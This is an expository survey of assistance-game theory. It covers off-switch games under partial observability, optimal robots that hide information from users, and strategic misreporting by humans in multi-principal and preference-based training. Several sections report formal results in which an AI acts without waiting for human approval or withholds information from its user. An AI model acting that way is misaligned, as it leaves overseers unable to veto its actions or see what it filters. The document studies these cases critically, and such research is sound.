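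Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human who knows the value of its action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* keeps the robot's three options (act, switch off, or propose the action and wait) but gives each player only part of the information that determines this value.

In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has either legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff if the code runs; otherwise the payoff is 0.

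| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. On version 1.0, running the unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Their average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the robot runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused because it might have been modern. This is the only optimal policy pair, so an optimal robot sometimes acts without waiting for a perfectly rational human who shares its payoff. A robot that never waited would average only 0.5, because it would make no use of the important information she has.

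If the robot could tell her which kind of code it had, it could always wait, and they would average 2. But a proposal to act doesn't include the reasons for it.

The paper shows that the original result still holds if the robot's observations add no information about the situation beyond what the human's observations provide. In that case, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always waits, even if the human doesn't know everything. If the robot knows at least as much as the human, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits.

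Between these extremes, more information for her does not always mean more deference. Another version of the file game has three operating systems.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot always waits for her answer. She agrees on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the robot can run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which she refuses only on 1.0. This raises the average payoff to 4/3. Her extra information lets them avoid the −5 payoff while still running code B on 1.1. But she must answer differently on 1.0 and 1.1 to achieve this, and those answers would be wrong if the robot also asked about code A.

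A similar example shows that a robot may defer less often after it loses information. So a designer can't count on making the robot defer more by giving the human more information or the robot less.

### How a few messages can reduce deference

If the robot can send the human enough messages to report everything it has seen, it has no reason to act alone, because it can always leave the decision to her. Allowing it fewer messages can give it more reason to act alone than allowing none.

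In the paper's example, the robot observes A₁, A₂ or A₃, and the human observes one of four equally likely values, B₁ to B₄. Each cell in the table is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation. The average payoff is therefore the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

| She sees | Robot sees A₁ | Robot sees A₂ | Robot sees A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
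| B₁ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B₂ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B₃ | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the robot always waits. The human can't tell the robot's observations apart, so she allows the action only at B₄, and their average payoff is 30/4 = 7.5.

With two messages available, the robot can tell her whether it has seen A₁ or A₂, and she can then also allow the action at B₁ or B₂, depending on the message. It has no message left for A₃, so it acts without asking when it sees A₃. The average rises to 39/4 = 9.75. The example works however unlikely A₁ and A₂ are, so adding the second message may change the robot from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. With a third message, it could report A₃ as well, go back to always waiting, and raise the average to 10.25.

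With two messages and the printed numbers, the robot could also average 9.75 by waiting every time and sending the same message for A₁ and A₃. The paper overlooks this tie. Changing the 1 in the table to 1.5 makes acting at A₃ strictly better, so the claim still holds.

This loss of deference raises the shared payoff, but according to the paper, a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. If it does, a robot that maximises it by avoiding her veto could do damage that the model doesn't include.

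The examples prove that such games exist when feedback is free, play lasts one round and the human is rational. The paper leaves open whether its examples resemble situations that arise often. Its authors suspect that the problem will matter most for powerful AI systems, which may observe far more than the people overseeing them. That worry is reasonable, but the proofs don't depend on the robot being powerful. For example, the robot with the legacy code knows just one simple fact.

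The game is also much harder to solve than the original. When both sides have private information, deciding whether some policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, even though the game has only one round.

The proof uses the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each player sees one randomly chosen point. Acting is rewarded if the two points are linked and is disastrous if they are the same point. The robot therefore never acts alone, and the two players must never both say yes to the same point. The points she says yes to form one group and the points the robot says yes to form the other, so the best pair of policies gives the best division of the network.

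The problem becomes easy again if the human ignores what the robot's behaviour implies and answers only from her own observation. A planner can work out her answers first and the robot's best response afterwards. But a human who answers this way can be worse off with more information.

In one example, each situation has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter, A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. The robot sees only the letter. Acting is worth 1 at number 1 with either letter, 2 at number 2 with A, −3 at number 2 with B, and −4 at number 3 with either letter. If the human sees the number, she agrees to the action only at 1, because its average value at 2 is −0.5, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she sees only whether the number is 3, she agrees at both 1 and 2. The robot then proposes the action with A and switches itself off with B, which raises the average payoff to 1/2, so a robot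 that could choose what she sees would show her less.

### An optimal robot that hides information

Emmons and colleagues ask when a robot that shares the human's objective would interfere with what she sees. They call an action observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effects on the world and the same payoff but give her a more informative view. View A is more informative than view B if a person could produce B by adding noise to A, without knowing the true state.

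The main example involves CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. A human asks her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of the ten versions, only some are available, and only some are compatible with her other software. She sees the list of available versions, and the robot sees which versions are compatible. Before she reads the list, the robot can hide any of the versions on it. She then installs one, and both receive a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

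The optimal robot hides every incompatible version, so the human can pick any version left on the list and it will always work. If the robot hid nothing, she would have to guess, and a count of the possible cases shows that she would succeed only about 53% of the time. In every optimal policy pair, therefore, the robot hides versions from her, even though she is rational and they want the same outcome.

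The robot can tell the human what it knows only by choosing what to hide. If it always shows her the full list, she loses that message and can't recover it by ignoring part of the list. This is why free information can hurt her here, despite the theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with Good, that it never hurts a single decision maker, who can always ignore it.

The contradiction disappears if we compare whole policies instead of single actions. If the human knows that the robot hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do if she didn't know why versions were missing. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair in which the robot's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. If the robot's policy in some optimal pair did interfere, the robot could switch to a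 more informative policy with the same effects. The human could then add the missing noise herself and act as before, so they would lose nothing.

The proof assumes that the human knows the robot's policy. If she does, she can form accurate probabilities about the world however much the robot hides, which is why Emmons and colleagues call the hiding interference rather than deception. A real user may not know what her assistant leaves out. Her ignorance does no harm in the CUDA example, because she can take the list at face value and still choose well.

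If the robot has no private information, it has no such reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that installs CUDA on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and averages 0.5. The optimal robot therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and others, in which a system trained on human feedback could gain by hiding error messages.

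The robot also has no need to hide anything if it can send her unlimited free messages. In the CUDA example, it could tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages would remove this need in practice, because they take time to read and she may misunderstand them.

### Hiding things to find out what she wants

A robot without private information may still interfere if the human doesn't play her best response. Suppose she has to pick one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little whether the processor is made by AMD or Intel. Later the robot will choose a machine for her. That machine is worth 10 if it is the type she prefers and 0 otherwise.

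Today both machines have ordinary processors, one from AMD and one from Intel. If she picks her favourite, she gets 1, but the robot learns only which maker she prefers. The robot can instead make one machine look like a graphics machine, so that her choice reveals the preference that matters later.

If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the honest display is worth 1 + 5 = 6, because she gets the right processor today but the robot has to guess the type of machine later. The false display is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because she gets the right processor only half the time today but the right type of machine later.

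She could convey the same thing without being misled if the players agreed that picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips", whatever the two machines are. This code also earns 10.5, but it requires her to ignore her preference between the processors in front of her. Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this, for the same reason that few people would adopt the reversed convention for paperclips and staples.

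If she plays her best response and the robot has no private information, an optimal pair without interference always exists, though it may rely on such a code. If both players can exchange unlimited messages, she can state her preferences and choose naturally, and the robot can leave the display alone. Letting only the robot send messages isn't enough, because in this game she is the one with information to share.

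### Hiding things from a person who makes mistakes

Interference can also help when neither player has private information. For example, a human about to run a command can set one of two flags. The better flag is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The robot can give her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a short summary that shows only which flag is better.

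A perfectly rational human averages 4 with either document. A noisily rational human with β = 1 averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. In this model, she makes more mistakes when less depends on her choice. After reading the manual, she sometimes learns that the better flag is worth only 1, in which case she chooses the wrong one 27% of the time. After reading the summary, she always treats the better flag as worth 4, its average, and chooses wrongly only 2% of the time.

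The result in this example comes entirely from how the human responds to the stakes. Emmons and colleagues explain it by saying that a long manual is easier to misinterpret, which is surely true of manuals, but the model doesn't include that effect. The result also reverses if she is less reliable. At β = 0.2, the manual is worth about 3.08 and the summary about 2.76. Before using this argument to shorten a document, a designer would need to know that real readers make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

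They also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one that she sees and one that the robot may see. The robot can hide products from her, and she chooses among the rest by the numbers she sees. When the robot had no private information, each product it hid reduced the payoff. The more the robot knew, the more products it should hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discards what she knows about it.

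A direct calculation for a robot that sees two of its five numbers shows the trade-off. (These averages follow from the rules of the game and do not appear in the paper.)

| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human chooses at random, the robot should hide all but one product, which amounts to making the choice for her. If she chooses well, it should hide only the product that looks worst to it.

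### Newer work and real assistants

In some recent theory, still only the human has private information. The 63% limit on efficient algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* applies even in that case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* includes the human's random errors in her hidden type, along with her tastes, but assumes that both players know the probability of each possible type.

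*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) tested whether information known to one player matters to its teammates in 37 scenarios from benchmarks where several programs learn to cooperate. It found evidence of this in 26 of them. In the cooking game Overcooked, the test detected it in 20% of layouts in the original version, where everyone sees everything, and in 82% of layouts in a later version designed to hide information from teammates. In many of the 26 scenarios, the hidden state of the environment did not make the task hard, so the two difficulties are at least partly separate. All the players were programs, but a designer could use a similar test to find out whether a task needs the harder, two-sided model.

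Emmons and colleagues expect the two-sided case to become more common as AI systems do more on their own. Assistants already search the web and return only summaries, and they can process far more text than a user could check. The proofs show that catching an assistant hiding something isn't enough to prove that its goals differ from the user's. They don't show that any existing assistant withholds information for the reasons described here, since they concern robots that already share the human's objective and play optimally. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they are filtering information and let users turn the filtering off.

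Open communication also has a computational advantage. If the human and the robot share all their private information, the game turns from a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP, which is probably much easier to solve. But sharing everything is seldom realistic when the robot has read a million lines of code and the human has only an afternoon to learn what it found.

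## Games with several humans who want different things

In the games so far, the robot has worked for one person and shared her payoff. She sometimes had to adjust her actions to teach it, as in the paperclips and staples game, but she had no reason to mislead it about what she wanted. A robot that works for several people with different wishes can't share a payoff with all of them. If it aims for a compromise, each person may gain by making it believe she wants something more extreme than she does.

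### Two people and an average

Suppose a robot sets the lights in a shared room to a level between 0 and 1. Two people each report a level, and the robot uses the average. Anna's ideal is 0.6 and Beth's is 0.9, and each wants the level to be as close as possible to her own ideal. (The example is an illustration and does not come from a paper.)

If both are honest, the level is 0.75. But if Anna expects Beth to report 0.9, she can report 0.3 and get her ideal level, 0.6. Beth's best reply is to report the maximum, 1.0, which raises the level to 0.65. Anna then lowers her report to 0.2, which returns the level to 0.6. Neither can now do better, because Anna has her ideal and Beth can't report more than 1.0. This is the only equilibrium in which the players don't randomise.

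A robot that believed these reports would be wrong about both ideals. If it knew that Anna and Beth were in equilibrium, it could infer that Anna's ideal is 0.6, since she could have moved the level up or down, but only that Beth's is at least 0.6. If it acted on this reasoning instead of averaging the reports, both would have a reason to change them.

The distances from the two people's ideals add up to 0.3 whether or not they are honest. Lying shifts the whole loss to Beth, who has less room to exaggerate.

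Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, everyone except at most one person exaggerates as far as the rules allow, however many people take part. If Carla joins with an ideal of 0.7, Anna reports 0 and the other two report 1, so the level is two thirds, which is nobody's ideal.

### Taking the median instead

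With three people, the robot can use the median, the middle report. If all three are honest, the median is 0.7. Anna would like a lower level, but any report below 0.7 leaves the median unchanged, and any report above 0.7 raises it. Beth would like a higher level, but she can only leave the median unchanged or lower it. Carla already has her ideal. The same argument works whatever the others report, so honesty is always a best reply. Economists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

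The method also works for two people if the robot includes a fixed number in the median. If that number is 0.5 and the two ideals are 0.6 and 0.9, the median is 0.6. Anna and Beth reached the same level when they lied under the averaging rule, but with the median the robot learns both ideals. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) reports Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that every strategyproof, efficient rule that treats n people alike takes the median of their n ideals and n − 1 fixed numbers.

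All this requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal level and likes other levels less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose instead that Beth wants bright light for reading, would settle for dim light and a film, and dislikes anything in between. If she honestly reports 0.9, the median is 0.7, but if she reports 0.1, the median is 0.6, which she prefers.

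According to *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011), only people with such unusual preferences have a reason to lie, but one such person can move the result from the middle to an extreme, even in a very large group. For example, if fifty people want 0.5 and fifty want 0, one more person decides between the two.

### Multi-principal assistance games

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N humans. Each human i has her own reward function R_i, which the robot doesn't know at the start. The robot maximises a combination of these functions, usually their sum, while each human maximises her own. With one human, this is an ordinary assistance game.

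They concentrate on apprenticeship learning, where each human i gives a demonstration τ_i and the robot then acts for everyone. Let g be the robot's rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour. If she cares only about what the robot does, human i chooses

$$\tau_i^* \in \arg\max_{\tau_i}\; \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big),$$

where τ_{−i} stands for the other people's demonstrations.

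The rule g is then a voting rule, with demonstrations as ballots and the robot's possible behaviours as candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if voters may rank the candidates in any order, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and allows at least three different winners must be a dictatorship. Allan Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide alone.

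A third option can give a voter a reason not to vote for her favorite. Suppose three people vote and the robot breaks ties at random. One has voted for A and another for B, and the third person likes C best and B second. Voting for C would create a three-way tie, while voting for B would make B win. If her values for the three options add up to 1, the tie is worth 1/3 to her, so she should vote for B whenever B is worth more than 1/3.

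A designer might hope that finding the best lie is too hard in practice. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, show that it is easy against a robot that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies Maximum-Entropy IRL. Such a robot reproduces the average feature totals φ of the demonstrations. If φ* is what a person would like it to reproduce, she should get as close as she can to

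$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^* - \sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

Anna used the same formula, since 2 × 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. A computer can find the closest demonstration in polynomial time.

The earlier paper tested a similar calculation with two simulated people on a small grid, one of whom acted strategically. When their tastes overlapped, the strategic person did best by following the path she most preferred. When the other person cared only about a feature she didn't value, she did better by following a misleading path.

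People can also exaggerate without doing any calculations. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the tweets people sent it, and pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than a day.

### Making it expensive to mislead the robot

A ballot is useful only for its effect on the result, but a demonstration can be useful in itself. Someone who shows a robot how to tidy a room also gets a tidier room. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have each person maximise

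$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big).$$

Here β is the weight she gives to the results of her own work relative to the robot's. (It is unrelated to the β of noisy rationality.) A mechanism is called "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

In the vote among A, B and C, suppose each person also receives the option she votes for, with β = 1. If C is worth u_C to her and B is worth u_B, an honest vote brings her u_C + 1/3 and a vote for B brings her 2u_B. Lying pays less often than before. The paper calculates that the share of possible preferences for which it can pay falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The same calculation for any β gives

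$$\frac{1}{3(1+2\beta)},$$

or 1/63 at β = 10. (The general formula is worked out here from the paper's set-up.) The share never reaches zero, because a person who likes B almost as much as C loses almost nothing by voting for B.

Ruling out lies completely requires a minimum gap between a person's best option and her next best. If rewards are whole numbers up to M, the paper proves that β > M is enough, because a misleading demonstration then loses her at least β and gains her at most M from the robot. For other rewards the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap. With rewards up to 10 and a gap of 0.5, β has to be above 20. The paper defines M as a limit on the reward for one step, but the argument needs a limit on the reward from everything the robot does.

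The earlier paper gives a version in which each person operates the robot for T rounds and receives the reward from whatever she chooses. The robot then acts once by itself, using the option that was the most frequent choice of the most people. To change her vote, a person has to choose something other than her favourite in about half of her rounds. If her favourite is worth at least ε more to her than anything else, and nothing is worth more than C, honesty is her best policy when

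$$T > \frac{2C}{\epsilon}.$$

With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that takes more than 20 rounds each. But if the robot then acted a thousand times, a lie could gain her a thousand times as much, and the same argument would require more than 20,000 rounds.

I think this is the main weakness of the approach, because people usually want a robot to do far more work than they did when showing it how, as in the paperclips and staples game. In one of the later paper's grid simulations, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

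Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the robot needs. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), each demonstrates her favourite, but the middle option has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each person have each option only once. An impatient person then chooses options in order of preference, which reveals her ranking. With m options, they prove that the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times the total the robot achieves on average.

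### Strategic feedback in preference-based training

A labeller who compares chatbot answers for a company usually isn't affected by the answer she picks, so the task gives her little reason to be honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want to steer the finished model towards their own preferences.

In the paper's example, two labellers judge responses by two features, here called detail and warmth. One labeller values only detail and the other only warmth. Response a scores 1/2 on both features, and response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that estimates both labellers' preferences and maximises their total payoff chooses a, which gives each of them 1/2. If the labeller who values detail answers as though she also disliked warmth, the method chooses b, which raises her payoff to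 3/4 and lowers the other labeller's to 0.

One person can do much more damage than this by lying. If she claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, the method can choose a response that is nearly worthless to everyone else.

Preventing labellers from gaining by lying can also lower the total value they receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. For example, a dictatorship, which follows only one labeller's preferences, might choose a response worth 1 to that labeller and nothing to the others, even though another response was worth almost 1 to everybody. With ten labellers, the chosen response would achieve about a tenth of the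 best total.

To do better, they estimate each labeller's preferences separately, take the median weight for each feature, and choose a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. They restrict the problem by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently within a range, so each feature can be treated as a separate vote on whether to have more or less of it. The assumption fails in the example with two responses, where more detail always comes with less warmth.

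Honesty is then only approximately optimal, because errors in the estimates can change which side the median falls on. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), for d features and n comparisons per labeller, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The loss of quality is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

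The right-hand term grows with the number of labellers. Ignoring constants, with 10 features and 100 labellers, it falls below 1 only after each labeller has made 100,000 comparisons.

The left-hand term is too optimistic. It relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows, which is true only if the two are equal in the population. If 60% of people give warmth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +2, the average is +0.2 but the median stays near −1. The method would remove warmth, although adding it would raise the total.

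Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the estimation errors and let people vote on each question the model will face. Voters state only which of two answers they prefer, so nobody can exaggerate. The paper proves that any such voting rule is strategyproof if more votes for an answer never make it less likely. One version picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. In the example with detail and warmth, it would choose each response half the time, for a total payoff of 0.875. The original method gave a total of 1 when the labellers were honest and 0.75 when one of them lied.

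In the worst case, when a few people care a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, picking people at random can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore applied the rule to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 people. It lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four. The choices came from existing datasets, so the test measures how much welfare is given up to encourage honesty, but not whether people would be honest.

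Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule if labellers make no random errors and the training questions resemble those the model will face. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), however, reports earlier work concluding that standard training implicitly uses a Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others, and that this can reward misreporting. For example, a labeller whose favourite has one serious rival can lower the rival's score by claiming to prefer even a bad answer to it. The two conclusions seem compatible, because the model in the proof chooses between two answers with probabilities that reflect the votes, while a system that always picks the top scorer gives labellers a reason to lower a rival's score.

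### Checking the answers or paying for them

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who exaggerate to gain influence or pay. The workers judge, for example, whether a road is congested, and the platform later checks their answers against road sensors and gives more weight to those who were right. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is then optimal and that total regret over T rounds grows only as √T. Under the median rule, regret grows in proportion to T because the median never gives full weight to the most accurate worker. They also report better results than existing methods when fine-tuning language models. But the method needs a correct answer to check against, so it can't be used for preferences that no sensor can measure, such as how bright Beth would like the room.

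Payments can work without such a check. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) uses a classic scheme that makes each person's payment depend on how her answers affect everyone else. Suppose Anna and Beth measure their dissatisfaction by the squared distance from their ideals, and the robot charges each of them for the other's dissatisfaction. If both are honest, Anna's own dissatisfaction is 0.15² = 0.0225 and her charge is the same, for a total of 0.045. If she reports 0.3 to get her ideal level, her dissatisfaction is 0 but her charge is 0.3² = 0.09, so she does better by telling the truth.

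The charge in effect gives Anna the same objective as the robot, which restores the common payoff of an ordinary assistance game. Landolt and colleagues have to estimate people's costs from pairwise comparisons, so their guarantee is approximate. With K comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as 1/√K. The scheme also requires knowing how people weigh money against the outcome, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.
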